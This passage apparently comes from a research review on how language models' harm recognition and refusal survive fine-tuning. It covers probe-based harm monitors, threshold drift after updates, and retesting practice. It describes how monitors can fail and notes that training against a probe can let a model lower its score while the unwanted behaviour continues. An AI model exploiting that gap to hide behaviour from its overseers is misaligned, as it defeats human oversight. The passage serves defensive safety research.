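These results seem to suggest that a model's ability to recognize a problem comes from pretraining and lasts, while its tendency to act on that recognition comes from post-training and is easily disrupted. The fine-tuning test in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* fits this pattern, as does the finding by Du and colleagues that a truthfulness direction survives post-training almost unchanged. An anonymous paper cited in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) also supports it. According to its title, safety probes trained on the base model "best withstand post-training and fine-tuning".

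But most of this evidence can't show whether a mechanism survives fine-tuning because of its age or because of its function. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests directly trains its answers but puts little pressure on its recognition of harm. The model can learn to comply by changing only what it does with that recognition, so the recognition might survive equally well if the model had learned it shortly before fine-tuning.

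The rule also has exceptions for both recognition and action. SFT made the harm signal in Olmo 2 easier to read, so some of a finished model's recognition of harm comes from post-training. The refusal direction that appeared in Olmo 2 1B during SFT stayed nearly the same through DPO and reinforcement learning. Qwen 1.5's chat model still depended on much of the base model's refusal mechanism, so refusal mechanisms from pretraining can last too.

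Durability under training is also different from reliability on difficult prompts, since the harm signal can survive fine-tuning and still be absent when somebody rewords a request. To test the rule properly, researchers would need to give the same further training to models that learned recognition late and action early and to models that learned them in the usual order. The safety-pretrained models from Maini and colleagues would be a good starting point for early action.

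### Using recognition that the model ignores

If a model detects harm but doesn't act on it, a developer can read the signal with a probe and have another program act on it. The Latent Guard works this way, and its designers report that it still works after harmful fine-tuning. *LLM Safety From Within* (2026) presents SIREN, a detector that combines signals from many layers. SIREN outperformed open guard models on several benchmarks while using 250 times fewer trainable parameters. Probes also need little extra compute because the model has already computed the activations, an advantage that *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) emphasises.

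Detecting harmful prompts with a probe is probably the most useful consequence of the separation between recognition and action, but a probe misses harm that the model doesn't recognize. If an attack has removed the harm signal from the prompt, a probe on the prompt can't detect it, although a second probe on the answer might detect the harm. Probes can also raise too many false alarms. The base-model probes that transferred to distilled models did this on harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

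An update can also make a working threshold much less effective. Suppose a probe's scores average 0 on harmless requests and 4 on harmful ones, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2 misses about 2% of harmful requests and flags about 2% of harmless ones. If an update lowers every score by 1, the same threshold misses about 16% of harmful requests. The AUROC doesn't change, because the order of the scores is the same, so a developer who checked only the AUROC would see no problem.

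*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) points out that a monitor depends on how one checkpoint represents things. It tests how unchanged probes perform after routine updates such as fine-tuning and quantization, which stores the weights with less precision to make the model cheaper to run.

The risk is greater if developers train the model to lower the probe's score, because the model can then change its representation without changing its behaviour. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) warns that a fixed probe's score can fall in this way while the unwanted behaviour continues, so it also tests probes that the researchers update or retrain as the model changes.

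### What to retest, and when

Developers should repeat the tests of both parts after every training stage, and after quantization or a customer's fine-tuning. A good test set would contain harmful requests and closely matched harmless ones, both plainly worded and disguised. It should cover each kind of harm separately, because the harmfulness direction can differ between kinds even when the refusal direction is much the same. For an agent, the test has to include complete tasks, since its answers to direct questions can be far better than its actions.

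For each harmful request the model answers, the developer should record whether a probe detected the harm. If it did, the developer can strengthen the connection between recognition and refusal, or use the probe to stop the answer. If not, the developer needs examples that improve recognition, and HARC's coupling and additional refusal directions are unlikely to help much.

A result from one checkpoint is a reason to run the same test on the next one, but it can't replace that test. Refusal directions found in base Gemma had little effect in the chat model, and even a probe that still ranks requests well may need a new threshold. Two checkpoints with the same refusal rate may respond differently to further training. A developer who plans more training can measure its effect by training and testing a copy of the model before changing the one people use.
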